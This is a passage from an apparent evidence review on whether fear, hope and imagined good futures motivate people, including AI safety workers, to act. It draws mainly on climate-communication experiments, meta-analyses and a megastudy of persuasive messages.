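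The theory may not fit extinction well. A nation or a religion can console someone who expects to die because it will outlive her, but it would not survive the end of humanity. A person who took extinction seriously might therefore find her worldview less comforting rather than more, but these experiments dealt only with people's own deaths.

### Fear that lasts for months

Nearly all the evidence so far concerns a single message or a single survey, but people who work on AI risk may be afraid for years. A single fear appeal can have a lasting effect. Tannenbaum and colleagues found effects about as large in the 27 samples whose experimenters waited more than two weeks to measure the outcome as in the other samples. The fear itself may not have lasted that long, since someone may book a vaccination while scared and still turn up after the fear has passed.

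Repeating a frightening message may not help. Three of the pooled experiments compared groups given the message once with groups given it several times, and in all three the repeated version did worse. In one, the effect was 0.22 after one exposure, 0.06 after two and −0.10 after three. But each of these groups had only about 30 people, and the other two experiments were also small, so the pattern could be due to chance.

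Fear appeals also had about twice the effect when they recommended something people do once, such as getting vaccinated (d = 0.43), as when they recommended something people must keep doing, such as exercising (d = 0.21). Tannenbaum and colleagues point out that the two kinds of message may have differed in other ways. Still, fear may well be better at getting someone to sign a petition about AI than at keeping them in a campaign for five years.

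The few studies that have followed people worried about the climate over time suggest a weaker link with action than one-off surveys do. *How Does Eco-Anxiety Relate to Pro-Environmental Behavior?* cites a 2023 study by Pavani and colleagues in which people who were one standard deviation more anxious went on to do about 0.15 standard deviations more for the environment, after the researchers adjusted for their earlier behaviour. It also cites work by Lutz and colleagues, who compared the same people at different times and found that when someone became more anxious than usual, their behaviour changed less than the differences between anxious and calm people would suggest. Lasting worry may also have made some of the Australian adolescents described earlier more depressed.

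Witte's model suggests how long-term fear could turn from useful to harmful. Someone who puts on sunscreen is safer within minutes, but a campaigner who writes to a politician about AI is in as much danger the next day as before. If the politician ignores her and a more powerful model comes out the following month, her sense of efficacy falls while the threat grows. She could pass the critical point and start avoiding the subject, even though nobody has sent her a frightening message. To test this, researchers would have to ask the same people every few months how serious they think the threat is, how much they think they can do about it, and how much they are doing.

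## Does hope make people act more, or does it let them relax?

People who are hopeful about climate change tend to do slightly more about it than others, but hopeful messages have hardly any effect on what people do next. Messages seem to work better when they show that ordinary people's efforts have succeeded, though it is unclear whether hope explains much of that effect. Nearly all of this research is about climate change and members of the public, so it is better evidence about recruiting people than about keeping them involved.

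### Two accounts of hope

The primary school teacher in the previous section heard that AI may kill everyone within ten years. Suppose she now reads that several governments plan to test powerful models before companies release them, and feels more hopeful.

Her hope could lead her to act. Few people write to a politician about a catastrophe they consider inevitable, so she probably has to think it preventable before she will try. In Snyder's theory, hopeful people also see more than one route to a goal, and each bit of progress gives them more energy. The psychologist Maria Ojala, whose work Geiger and colleagues discuss, thinks hope also makes a frightening subject bearable, so people can keep facing it for a long time.

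But hope could also let people relax. They act partly because fear is unpleasant, and good news can remove the fear before they have done anything, especially if it suggests that someone else is handling the problem. Sceptics call this kind of hope "hopium", a blend of hope and opium.

Van Zomeren, Pauls and Cohen-Chen (2019), in *Is hope good for motivating collective action*, describe the same contrast in Richard Lazarus's terms. Problem-focused coping changes the situation, while emotion-focused coping changes how a person feels about it. Lazarus thought people lean towards emotion-focused coping when the situation seems beyond their control. The teacher has almost no control over AI, so hope may be more likely to soothe her than to soothe a safety researcher, who has a little. Being soothed isn't always a mistake, since someone who can do nothing useful about a danger gains little from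 fearing it.

Climate campaigners have argued for years about whether hope makes people act more or lets them relax. According to *Can you picture it* (Troy et al., 2025), some researchers warn that purely frightening messages make the problem look insurmountable and leave people feeling helpless, while others worry that people who lose sight of the threat will become complacent.

### Good news about emissions

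In 2014, global carbon emissions did not grow, for the first time in 40 years. Hornsey and Fielding (2016), in *A cautionary note about messages of hope*, tested whether news like this would encourage people to do more. In their first survey, of 574 people, those with stronger negative emotions about climate change were much more motivated to help reduce it and felt more able to do so. Hope was much more weakly linked to both.

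In one experiment, 431 people read an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral message about progress in cutting emissions. Those who read the optimistic message felt less at risk and less distressed than those who read the pessimistic one, and as a result they were less motivated to act. The optimistic message also didn't make people feel more able to help, although that was the main reason to expect it to motivate them.

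This is the best experimental evidence for hopium, because perceived risk, distress and motivation all differed in the way the theory predicts. But the comparison is between an optimistic message and a pessimistic one, so the pessimistic message may have raised motivation rather than the optimistic one lowering it.

The optimistic message also included information that the problem was growing more slowly than people might have thought, which is a reason to worry less regardless of hope. Similarly, if an AI company showed that a new safety technique worked much better than expected, it would be reasonable for a researcher to become less alarmed, as long as she didn't relax more than the result justified.

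### Telling people that success is possible

Van Zomeren and colleagues tried to raise hope without saying that the problem had become smaller. In three experiments with a total of 1,020 Americans, some participants read that the world could still keep global warming to 2°C, and others read that this was nearly impossible. Everyone then answered questions about hope, anger, several kinds of efficacy, and whether they intended to join protests or take other collective action.

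One of these questions was about participative efficacy, the belief that one's own contribution makes some difference to a joint effort. It lies between personal and collective efficacy. A protester with participative efficacy thinks a march is slightly more likely to succeed if she goes, though she doesn't expect to change a law by herself.

| Experiment | Participants | Effect of the "still possible" text on hope | Correlation of hope with intention to act | Correlation of participative efficacy with intention to act | Correlation of anger with intention to act |
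|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 288 | Raised it (d about 0.27) | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 238 | No reliable change | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 494 | Raised it (d about 0.19) | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The text did not reliably change people's intentions to act, their anger or their sense of efficacy in any of the experiments. Van Zomeren and colleagues concluded that hope about climate change mainly helps people manage their feelings. The text did not raise hope in the second experiment, and they suspect this is because they ran it shortly after the United States announced it would leave the Paris climate agreement.

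The data don't fully support this conclusion. The researchers did not measure whether hopeful participants felt calmer or happier, so they inferred the soothing effect from finding no effect on action. The experiments were also far too small to detect the effect one should expect. In the third, the text raised hope by 0.19 standard deviations, and the correlation between hope and intentions was 0.27. Even if that correlation were entirely due to hope increasing intentions, the text would have raised intentions by only 0.19 × 0.27, or about 0.05 standard deviations. The researchers would have needed about 12,000 participants for an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small.

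### What people are hopeful about

Geiger and colleagues avoid the problem of small samples by pooling studies. They found 38 articles reporting 46 studies, and 39 of those studies measured both hope and engagement. The average correlation was 0.18, but it varied widely between kinds of hope. The last column of the table gives the chance that the more hopeful of two people is also the more engaged.

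| What people were hopeful about | Studies | Correlation with engagement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions they could take, alone or with others | 7 | 0.40 | 63% |
| A particular goal or solution | 13 | 0.26 | 58% |
| Climate change, after reading or watching a message about it | 9 | 0.25 | 58% |
| Life in general | 3 | 0.20 | 56% |
| Climate change in general | 9 | 0.13 | 54% |
| Climate change not being serious, or solving itself | 5 | −0.40 | 37% |

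Hope in the last row is based on denial. Undark's *The Upside of Climate Pessimism* (2024) quotes a survey statement that people needn't worry about global warming "because nature will take care of it". The survey contrasted this false hope with constructive hope, such as the belief that "humanity will rise to the occasion". It also distinguished doubt that others would do enough from fatalism, the belief that humans could do nothing because nature was too powerful. People who had constructive hope, or who doubted that others would do enough, were more willing to take political action. People with false hope or fatalistic views were less engaged.

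People's hopes about AI differ in the same way. One person thinks governments could agree on limits if enough voters asked for them. Another thinks superhuman AI is hype, or that any sufficiently intelligent machine will be kind. A survey whose only question was "How hopeful are you about AI?" would group them together, although only the first has a reason to act.

The correlation of −0.40 doesn't prove that hope makes people relax. People who think there is no problem wouldn't work on it anyway, and that belief, rather than hope, is why they are relaxed. Some people may also adopt a comforting view because they don't want to give up flying or eating beef.

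The correlation of 0.40 for hope about actions may partly reflect action making people more hopeful. Ojala's *Hope and climate-change engagement from a psychological perspective* (2023), a review of recent research, concludes that collective action can produce constructive hope. Also, asking people how hopeful they feel when they think about what they can do is close to asking them about efficacy.

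Results varied widely even within these categories. Geiger and colleagues estimate that a new study could find a correlation with engagement anywhere from −0.24 to 0.46 for hope about climate change in general, and from 0.05 to 0.66 for hope about actions. Hope about actions should therefore nearly always go with at least slightly more engagement.

### What hopeful messages do

The 24 experiments that Geiger and colleagues collected tested 33 ways of raising hope. Their average effect on engagement, as mentioned earlier, was very small (d = 0.08). The results again depended on the type of treatment:

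| Treatment | Number tested | Effect on engagement (d) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saying that action could keep conditions as they are now | 3 | −0.19 | −0.39 to 0.01 |
| A mixture of several approaches | 8 | 0.04 | −0.08 to 0.16 |
| Saying that society can solve the problem | 12 | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Stressing how important the problem is | 6 | 0.12 | −0.02 to 0.25 |
| Saying that the individual can help | 2 | 0.18 | −0.02 to 0.39 |
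| A training course or simulation | 2 | 0.49 | 0.31 to 0.68 |

The 12 messages about what society can do are the most typical hopeful messages, like the teacher's news about governments testing AI models. Their average effect was close to zero, and the confidence interval is narrow enough to make a large average effect in either direction unlikely. This suggests that such messages don't usually energise people or make them complacent.

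The negative result for preserving present conditions may reflect complacency, or it may only show that warnings motivate people. The experiments had no neutral comparison group, and participants in the other group read about the severe harm that would follow if nobody acted.

The better results rest on very little evidence. Both messages about what individuals can do come from one experiment, Feldman and Hart's *Using Political Efficacy Messages to Increase Climate Activism* (2015), which compared them with a message about the harm from climate change. The figure of 0.49 comes from two studies. One trained environmental educators to talk about climate change, and the other had people role-play with a computer simulation of the climate. Both compared participants' answers before and after, without a control group.

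People who attend a course on talking about the climate may have been about to talk about it more anyway, and they know what the trainers would like to hear. The course might still have worked, but perhaps because it taught a skill. The educators' study attributed the course's success to an increase in pathways, Snyder's term for seeing ways to reach a goal, rather than in agency. An AI safety fellowship is more like such a course than like a hopeful article, since it gives people a method and something specific to do.

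### Does the extra hope explain the extra engagement?

Geiger and colleagues could also check whether the small average effect of 0.08 was about what hope should produce. The treatments raised hope by 0.31 standard deviations on average. In the surveys, a person one standard deviation more hopeful was on average 0.18 standard deviations more engaged. If hope caused all of that difference, the treatments should have raised engagement by

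0.31 × 0.18 ≈ 0.06

This is close to 0.08, so perhaps hopeful messages have small effects because a short text doesn't raise hope much. Even if that's right, a message would have to raise hope by a whole standard deviation, about three times as much as these did, to raise engagement by 0.18.

However, the calculation assumes that hope causes engagement, which is the point in question. The estimate of 0.08 is also imprecise, with a confidence interval from almost zero to 0.17, so several other predictions would have matched it equally well.

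A more direct test is whether the treatments that raised hope most also raised engagement most, as we would expect if hope increases engagement. Across all the treatments, engagement rose by 0.30 for each additional standard deviation of hope, but this result depended entirely on the educators' course, which had greatly increased both. When Geiger and colleagues left the course out, the slope became −0.14, with a confidence interval from −0.46 to 0.17. The other treatments therefore showed no sign that more hope meant more engagement, though a modest benefit remains possible. The successful treatments may have raised something else, such as efficacy, with hope as a side effect.

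### A test of 17 messages

A megastudy tests many treatments on the same outcomes so that researchers can compare them fairly. In *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*, Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026) assigned 31,324 Americans to one of 17 treatments, each lasting about five minutes, or to a control group that watched a video about tying knots. One treatment, the letter to a future adult, came from the 63-country tournament, and other researchers had proposed the remaining 16. Afterwards participants could sign a petition, write to their political representative, donate money, share a video or promise to take other actions.

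The most consistently successful treatment combined collective efficacy with emotional benefits. Participants read that the Sunrise Movement, a campaign group, had helped to win the Inflation Reduction Act, a large American climate law. They also read that taking action would make them happier and help them "build deep connections with others". They then wrote about experiences of this kind. They scored 10 points higher than the control group on a 100-point scale for public advocacy, such as sharing information and going to marches (d = 0.30), and 6 points higher for political advocacy (d = 0.16). An appeal to keep America's natural wonders pure and sacred did almost as well, and the difference could be due to chance.

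The score averages several things that people did or promised to do, so a 10-point rise doesn't mean that an extra 10% of people took action. The promises are hard to trust, because 65% of the control group committed to attending climate marches, but only 16% were willing to share a short video.

Other messages did best on the two outcomes with direct consequences. A patriotic appeal increased letters to politicians the most, raising the share of people who wrote one from 41% to roughly 47%. The appeal to purity increased donations the most, by about 70 cents out of a possible $10.

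One of the less successful treatments used stories meant to stir both hope and anger. In one story, two protesters persuade a town to ban dirty fuel and help poorer residents replace their stoves. In another, a senator blocks climate action to protect his wife's income. Goldwert and colleagues do not name these stories among the best treatments, although the first shows collective action succeeding. This treatment had participants notice their emotions, whereas the best one told them what campaigns had achieved and what they themselves could gain by joining in.

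RNA News' *Link to climate activism is seven times stronger for anger* describes a survey of about 2,000 Norwegian adults in which anger had a seven times stronger link than hope with plans to join a climate protest. One might therefore have expected anger to help more. But about 10% of the answers showed anger against climate action, for instance at climate policies, according to PsyPost's *How does climate related anger influence public engagement*. Angry people may also protest because they already blame someone in particular, and a short story about an invented senator doesn't give readers such a target.

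The other treatment combined threat with efficacy, as Witte's model recommends. It described floods, droughts and heat waves, stressed that children and the poor would suffer most, and offered possible solutions. Goldwert and colleagues found it less effective than the treatment that combined collective efficacy with emotional benefits. This is some evidence against the model, but participants also had to write about whether climate action would make the world fairer, which has little to do with whether they could achieve anything.

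A smaller experiment with Canadian students, which Geiger and colleagues describe, favours Witte's view. Students supported climate policies most when a message combined efficacy with a warning about losses, although they felt more hopeful when it combined efficacy with a more positive message. Threat and hope can also go together. *Communicating the health implications of global environmental change* (Chan, Koh and colleagues, 2026), a review of 54 studies, cites one in which describing a threat and then a way to reduce it increased hope.

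The effects of the best treatment probably faded. Two weeks later, Goldwert and colleagues invited participants to take similar actions and found no difference between any treatment and the control group. Only about a quarter of participants returned, or roughly 450 per group if the losses were even. With groups of that size, the study would almost certainly have detected the full effect on public advocacy if it had lasted, but could easily have missed an effect half as large. The people who returned were also younger, so they may not have been typical.

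### Hope or efficacy?

In the megastudy's analysis, efficacy beliefs explained most of the best treatment's effect. But participants rated their efficacy and emotions after they had the chance to act, and someone who has just written to a politician may feel more effective because of it. Follow-up experiments that tested the treatment's two parts separately are more informative. Neither part worked as well alone as both did together, so the emotional part seems to have contributed something.

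However, that part promised happiness and friendship, which people can gain even from a campaign that fails, so it had little to do with hope. A safety researcher who thinks humanity will probably not survive could still enjoy working with her colleagues, and on this evidence that enjoyment might matter more than an optimistic forecast.

*The narrative of policy change* (Page, Ruebeck and Walsh, 2023) comes closer to separating the effect of good news from that of efficacy. In an online experiment with about 6,000 people, some learned about the Inflation Reduction Act. Learning about it barely strengthened their belief that the government responds to citizens (0.07 standard deviations) and did not affect their climate advocacy. Others watched a short fictional film about campaigners, loosely based on how the law came about. The film strengthened the same belief by 0.5 standard deviations,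 increased the number of people looking for information about climate marches by 54%, and raised donations to lobbying organisations by 19%.

The best message in the megastudy mentioned the same law and presented it as a victory for campaigners. This suggests that people need to see a connection between the good news and the efforts of people like them. But a film is also more moving than a summary of a law, and Page and colleagues think emotions may have played a part along with beliefs.

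Three studies by van Zomeren and colleagues had similar results. In all three, participative efficacy correlated more strongly than hope with intentions to act. Among people with similar levels of efficacy, anger and other motives, the more hopeful ones intended to do less in the first study. This pattern was weaker in the second study and could have been chance, and it disappeared in the third, which was the largest.

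The negative result is unreliable evidence that hope makes people relax once efficacy is controlled for. In the first experiment, hope and group efficacy had a correlation of 0.78, so hardly anyone was high in one and low in the other. Statistical estimates of their separate effects depend on those few unusual people.

Hope may be necessary for action but not sufficient. In an earlier study, Cohen-Chen and van Zomeren found that people who believed their group could be effective were more willing to take collective action, but only if they were also hopeful. This makes sense, because a group's abilities don't matter if nothing can prevent the disaster. Most participants in climate experiments already have some hope, so giving them a little more might not make them more willing to act. But van Zomeren and colleagues looked for the same pattern in their three climate experiments and did not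 find it.

Someone writing about AI could say "governments are starting to take this seriously" or "lawmakers changed this bill after thousands of people wrote to them". The second seems more likely to make people write to lawmakers, but only if it is true. Messages about efficacy are also less useful for people who doubt that there is a problem. In the megastudy, most treatments had little effect on Republicans, who are more sceptical of climate policy. Many people are also sceptical that AI could cause extinction.

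### People who already work on the problem

The teacher has to decide whether to start acting, but a safety researcher already works on AI all day, so for her it matters more whether hope would help her continue. Hardly any of the hope studies sampled activists or measured engagement later, and two of the three experiments that did measure it later had no control group. These studies can't show whether hope acts as the buffer that Ojala describes, which would matter most after months of bad news.

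Research on other demanding causes doesn't fill the gap. Park, Williams and Zurba (2020) found that researchers had argued about the value of hope in conservation but had seldom studied whether it helps conservation workers persist. Sawyer and Clair (2022) write that a culture of hope may help an organisation with a very large problem, but can also harm it when the hope begins to wane. An AI safety organisation that keeps its staff going with optimism may therefore struggle when a project fails.

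Hope could also improve the quality of people's work without making them do more of it. Sustainability Online's *Hope, not fear, can inspire creative problem-solving around sustainability, study suggests* describes research in which people watched either a hopeful or a frightening climate video before researchers tested their creativity. If hope helps, it would be valuable in AI safety, where researchers need new ideas more than extra hours. But comparing only two videos can't show whether hope made people more creative or fear made them less so.

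Hornsey and Fielding found that optimistic news reduced distress, which is a drawback if the aim is to recruit people. It might be an advantage for a researcher who already works 70 hours a week and can't relax. She could become a little more complacent, work 50 hours and still be in the field in five years. Nobody has tested whether hope has this effect, and it would look like a failure in an experiment that measured only how much people did that day.

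## Does picturing a good future help people work towards it?

People who picture a better society often say they are more willing to work for one, but there is little evidence yet that they actually do more work towards it. Daydreaming about personal success may leave people with less energy, unless they also think about the obstacles. None of the main experiments involved picturing a good future with AI.

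A vision is a picture of a good outcome, whereas hope requires believing that the outcome is possible. A safety researcher can hope that humanity will survive without any idea of what life would be like afterwards, and a novelist can describe a paradise she considers impossible. A vision might give people hope, because they may find a future more believable once they can imagine an ordinary day in it, but it might also destroy hope if the details seem absurd.

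### The case for visions

Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, introduced existential hope as the counterpart of existential risk. They define it as the chance of an existential eucatastrophe, which is a jump in the expected value of the future. "Eucatastrophe" is J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. Expected value is the sum of each possible future's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a tyranny rules the world, and people have a 5% chance of ever escaping to a future worth 100 units. If life under the tyranny is worth nothing, the expected value is 5. If people escape and the good future is then certain, the expected value jumps to 100.

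In this sense, existential hope is neither a feeling nor a picture. Someone in despair could agree that the chance is 5%.

The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports new technologies, uses the term more loosely. Foresight Institute's *Existential Hope* describes a programme with seven fellows a year and a podcast on which experts explain what a good future looks like to them. The institute argues that people pay a lot of attention to threats and little to what they should aim for, and that ["we cannot create what we cannot imagine"]. Future of Life Institute's *Foresight Institute* (2026) lists a grant of $485,000 to expand the programme.

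People who make this argument about AI point out that safety researchers have names for many things they want to prevent but few for what they want to achieve. They expect good visions to attract talented people and to give rival countries something to cooperate on. A vision might also help safety researchers keep going, since they will mostly see nothing happen if they succeed, unlike a surgeon who sees her patients recover.

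The slogan is too strong, though. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's own examples of eucatastrophes include the origin of life, which happened before anyone existed to imagine it. People can also want to prevent extinction just because they like their lives and their children, without picturing the year 2100. Experiments can test whether a vision of the future gives them extra motivation.

### Daydreams and energy

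The psychologist Gabriele Oettingen has long suspected that pleasant daydreams reduce effort, because people who picture success enjoy some of it in advance and relax. In one of her earlier studies, students who had more positive fantasies about someone they had a crush on were less likely to start a relationship with that person over the next five months. But shyness may have made students both daydream more and hold back from starting a relationship. *Positive fantasies about idealized futures sap energy* (Kappes and Oettingen, 2011) reports four experiments that tested whether daydreams reduce energy by assigning them to participants at random.

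In the first experiment, 164 female students imagined wearing beautiful high-heeled shoes. Half then imagined everyone admiring them, while the others asked themselves whether the shoes were really so wonderful. Systolic blood pressure, which rises when people prepare for effort, fell by 1.7 points in the first group and hardly changed in the second. In the second experiment, 50 students who expected to enter an essay contest imagined either that everything went well and they won the $200 prize, or that things went badly. Those who imagined winning felt less excited, enthusiastic and active than the others.

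The third experiment is the most relevant to persistence because it lasted a week. Students imagined the week ahead, either as ideal or however they liked. Those who imagined an ideal week felt less energetic straight afterwards, and a week later they reported having coped less well with everyday demands (5.7 against 6.6, presumably on a 7-point scale). In the last experiment, happy daydreams lowered blood pressure more when they concerned a pressing need, such as a drink for thirsty students. If that generalises, a fantasy about humanity being safe could be especially relaxing for someone who fears extinction.

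The evidence is fragile. The main results of the first two experiments, and the result for the week as a whole, only just reached statistical significance, and such results often shrink or vanish when other researchers repeat the experiments. Only 40 of the 49 students in the third experiment came back, and the group that had imagined an ideal week lost more students. The averages for the week are also oddly high, given that the questions covered things like feeling pressed for time. Imagining the future also doesn't generally seem to harm performance. A meta-analysis of 123 comparisons found that mental simulation improved behaviour by about half a standard deviation.

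These fantasies also left out every difficulty, but a vision of the future can include difficulties. In 2025 the Foresight Institute published AI Pathways, two scenarios that describe tensions and trade-offs as well as benefits. Kappes and Oettingen's results therefore give more reason to worry about a glossy picture of a world without disease than about a scenario in which people have to solve problems to get there.

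### Adding the obstacle

Mental contrasting, which Oettingen developed, means imagining a wished-for future and then the obstacle in its way. *Mental contrasting and energization transfer to low expectancy tasks* (2023) gives the example of a student who wants to write an excellent essay and imagines first the relief of having written it, then being distracted.

An AI safety researcher could use it while building a test of whether AI models behave worse when they think nobody is watching.

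1. She chooses a wish that matters to her and that she could achieve, such as finishing the test within three months.
2. She imagines the best outcome in detail. An engineer at an AI company runs her test and finds a dangerous fault in time to fix it.
3. She looks for the main obstacle and imagines that too. She spends most mornings reading alarming news about AI and is too tense to work afterwards.

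Many researchers add an if-then plan, called an implementation intention. Hers might be "If I open a news site before lunch, I will close it and start the next experiment."

In Oettingen's theory, contrasting makes people work harder if they expect to succeed, but makes them hold back if they don't. This is usually sensible because it saves effort for achievable goals, but it makes "humanity survives" a bad wish for this exercise. The researcher controls few of the obstacles, and if her p(doom) is 90%, she should end up with less energy than before. Finishing her test is a better wish, because she can expect to do that even with the same p(doom).

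However, the evidence that mental contrasting discourages pessimists is uncertain. FORRT's *Mental contrasting instigates goal pursuit by linking obstacles of reality* records a failed replication by Milyavskaya and colleagues (2026). Among people with low expectations, they found no reliable difference between those who had used mental contrasting and those who had thought about something irrelevant. Mental contrasting may therefore neither help nor harm pessimists.

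*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions* (Wang, Wang and Gai, 2021) pooled 24 studies of mental contrasting combined with if-then plans. The average effect on reaching goals was g = 0.34 (g is d corrected for small samples). Small studies with disappointing results seemed to be missing, and adjusting for this lowered the estimate to 0.24. By the earlier conversion, an effect of 0.24 means that a random person who used the technique has about a 57% chance of doing better than a random person who didn't.

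Even that may be too high for people who learn the technique from a web page. Two of the studies, both of online courses, included 13,909 of the 15,907 participants and found effects of only 0.09 and 0.06 on whether people finished. The other studies each had fewer than 300 people, and many relied on participants' own reports of how they had done. The effect was larger when an experimenter taught the technique in person (0.47) than when people followed written instructions (0.28), so a workshop might help more than a worksheet.

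Most of these studies also tested several techniques together, so they can't show whether picturing the good outcome contributes anything. Noticing an obstacle and planning for it might account for the whole effect. The if-then plans, at least, may not be essential. *Mental contrasting for health behaviour change* (2019) found an effect of 0.28 for mental contrasting on health up to four weeks later, about the same as for mental contrasting combined with if-then plans. The effect was larger after up to three months, which is encouraging, but three months is short compared with a career.

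People also use mental contrasting without being asked. In *Spontaneous Goal-Related Cognition Predicts Well-Being and Real-World Goal Attainment Across Adulthood*, researchers had people think aloud and later checked their progress on their goals. People who did more mental contrasting overall made no more progress, but those who used it in a larger share of their thoughts about goals made more. The researchers looked at this share only in a follow-up analysis.

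### Imagining a better society

A safety researcher's test is her own project, whereas everyone would share a good future with AI. Research on utopian thinking is closer to the second case. It distinguishes three effects that picturing an ideal society might have: making people want to change their own society, making them more critical of it, or giving them an escape from it (which psychologists call compensation). A teacher who pictures a world where AI has halved everyone's working week might join a campaign for it, notice how few people stand to profit from AI at present, or just enjoy the thought.

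In *Functions of Utopia*, Fernando, Burden and colleagues (2018) first found that people more inclined to utopian thinking were more willing to change society, more critical of it, and more likely to escape from it in daydreams. Picturing a good future can apparently appeal to daydreamers as well as reformers. In the second study, participants who were asked to imagine their own utopia became more willing to change and criticise society. A third study suggested that this effect came from mental contrasting, in which people imagine the ideal first and then compare their own society with it.

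Someone who compares utopia with the present may notice only that the present is worse, whereas the researcher identified a particular obstacle. It's not surprising that this comparison leads to criticism, but intentions measured in the same session can't show whether it also leads to years of work.

*Utopia and Ideology in Cultural Dynamics* suggests that the most basic use of a utopia is to give people an alternative. This might matter for AI, where many people assume that companies will build ever more powerful systems whatever anyone does. One of the Foresight Institute's two scenarios has strong AI tools that people can control because the tools have little ability to act alone. Reading about this scenario can weaken the belief that only one future is possible, even if the reader doesn't find it likely.

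What people picture also seems to matter. In eight studies in 2013, Paul Bain and colleagues asked 595 people to imagine society in 2050 after a change such as successful climate action, legal marijuana or looser abortion laws. Participants rated how that society would differ from today's in crime, inequality, education and technology, and in people's values, warmth, morality and competence. When the researchers controlled for the other ratings, only the expectation that people would be warmer and more moral consistently predicted support for the change today.

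Visions of AI tend to feature cured diseases, cheap energy and enormous wealth. If Bain's team is right, a vision might win more support by also showing whether neighbours still help each other and what people do for their parents. But the studies were correlational, so people's existing views of a policy may have shaped whether they expected it to make everyone nicer or worse.

*Greens or space invaders* (Fernando, O'Brien and colleagues, 2020) compared two common kinds of utopia, one green and one from science fiction. Participants associated the green one with warmth, positive emotions and other good qualities. This is awkward for people who want to promote a future full of advanced AI, which most readers would probably class as science fiction.

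*The Future Will Be Green, or Not at All* (Daysh, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) compared the effects of picturing good and bad climate futures in two experiments with 853 people. Some participants chose images of a future in which society had dealt with climate change and wrote about that future. Others did the same for a future in which society had not, and a control group did neither. Picturing the good future made people more hopeful, and more hopeful people intended to take more collective action. In the second experiment, picturing the bad future made people more afraid, and more fearful people also intended to take more collective action.

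An indirect effect is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers assigned the futures at random but not the hope, and hopeful people may intend to act for other reasons. The texts that van Zomeren and colleagues used, described in the previous section, sometimes raised hope without changing intentions. The effect was also likely to be small. When planning the experiment, Daysh and colleagues assumed a typical strength of 0.24 for each of the two steps, which implies an indirect effect of about 0.06 (0.24 × 0.24).

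### Letters from 2050

In the 63-country tournament described earlier, writing a letter to a future adult slightly increased support for climate policy. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026) tested the reverse, with parents receiving letters from 2050. The participants were 1,654 Americans whose youngest child was 15 or under. One group received letters that an AI model wrote as if it were the parent's own child, using the child's name, age and city. Another received letters from an unnamed person, and the control group read a list of facts. Every group read about two futures, one in which the public had supported strong climate policies and one in which it had rejected them.

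The letters described the child's recent wedding. In the good future, it took place under "a canopy of trees that weren't even saplings in your time". In the bad one, it was held indoors because the air was polluted.

Before collecting data, the researchers had registered two main outcomes, and neither set of letters reliably changed them:

| Compared with the list of facts | Letters from a stranger | Letters from one's own child |
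|---|---|---|
| Support for climate policy (7-point scale) | −0.01 (−0.20 to 0.18) | −0.05 (−0.25 to 0.14) |
| Share of people donating a 50-cent bonus to plant trees | +3 points (−2 to 9) | +4 points (−2 to 10) |

The brackets show 95% confidence intervals, which rule out a large effect on policy support but not a modest effect on donations. Letters from one's own child did no better than letters from a stranger.

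As planned, the researchers analyzed only people who had opened both futures, but far fewer people did so in the letter groups. If the three groups started out the same size, about 82% of the control group remained, compared with 64% and 59% of the letter groups. The letters had no detectable effect, even though parents who kept reading long letters about the climate probably cared more about it than those who stopped, which should have made the letters look more effective than they were.

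The researchers then explored why, though these results are more speculative. Parents who read the letters felt more empathy with people living in 2050, by 0.63 points for the stranger's letters and 0.54 for the child's. Each extra point of empathy went with 0.52 points more support for climate policy, so the stranger's letters would add about 0.33 points of support through empathy (0.63 × 0.52). But among people with similar empathy and similar scores on the other measures, those who had read the letters were 0.31 points less supportive, which almost cancels out that increase.

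The letters may have both moved people and put them off. One possible reason they put people off is that readers of the letters thought the good future less likely than the control group did, by 0.42 points for the stranger's letters and 0.30 for the child's. Perhaps people doubted a story in which the world's governments came together in 2030 more than they doubted a list of facts. However, the researchers hadn't planned this last analysis, and they did not assign empathy or doubt at random. Parents who already supported climate policy, for example, may have found it easier to empathise.

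The control group read about the same good future in plainer words, so the trial tested whether emotion and personal detail improve a vision, not whether people need one. Because everyone also read about a bad future, the trial can't show what a good one would do alone.

### Writing oneself into a future

People may find a future more convincing if they help to write it. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou et al., 2026) reports two experiments in which participants wrote stories about their own lives in imagined futures where something had gone wrong. An AI system wrote the opening of each story from details about the participant, then suggested short continuations that the participant could accept or ignore. In the first experiment's scenario, cuts to science funding led to a 14-month wait for a medical specialist. In the second, a cyberattack on satellites disrupted daily life.

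The researchers compared these stories with a professionally written story on the same subject, and with using the same system to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity. They measured how close the risk felt to people's own lives and how much people supported policies to prevent it. The differences are in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Compared with | Science funding (1,007 people) | Satellite security (894 people) |
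|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling that the risk is close | Professional story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Feeling that the risk is close | Irrelevant writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for policy | Professional story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for policy | Irrelevant writing | 0.10 (not reliable) | 0.67 |

Writing made both risks feel closer, but it strongly changed people's views only about satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect this is because people had firmer opinions about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage. In that experiment, writing had almost no effect on policy support among people who already knew the subject fairly well. If the same is true of AI, writing about the future would change the minds of people who have hardly thought about it, but have little effect on safety researchers.

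Details helped some people and put others off. The 14-month wait was among the most common reasons participants gave both for the story working and for it failing. One participant found the satellite story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Others became so absorbed in their own predicament that they lost sight of the policy, and a few objected to false details, such as a phone call to an aunt who had died.

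Both futures were bad, and Ashkinaze and colleagues leave good futures for later research. The results might not apply to good futures, because people can easily see how losing card payments would affect an ordinary day but may struggle to picture benefits they have never had. A good future might also feel close without making anyone act, if people enjoy imagining it the way Kappes and Oettingen's students enjoyed imagining shoes. The researchers measured all the outcomes straight after the writing, so the experiments can't show whether the feeling lasts.

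### Futures that are strange or disputed

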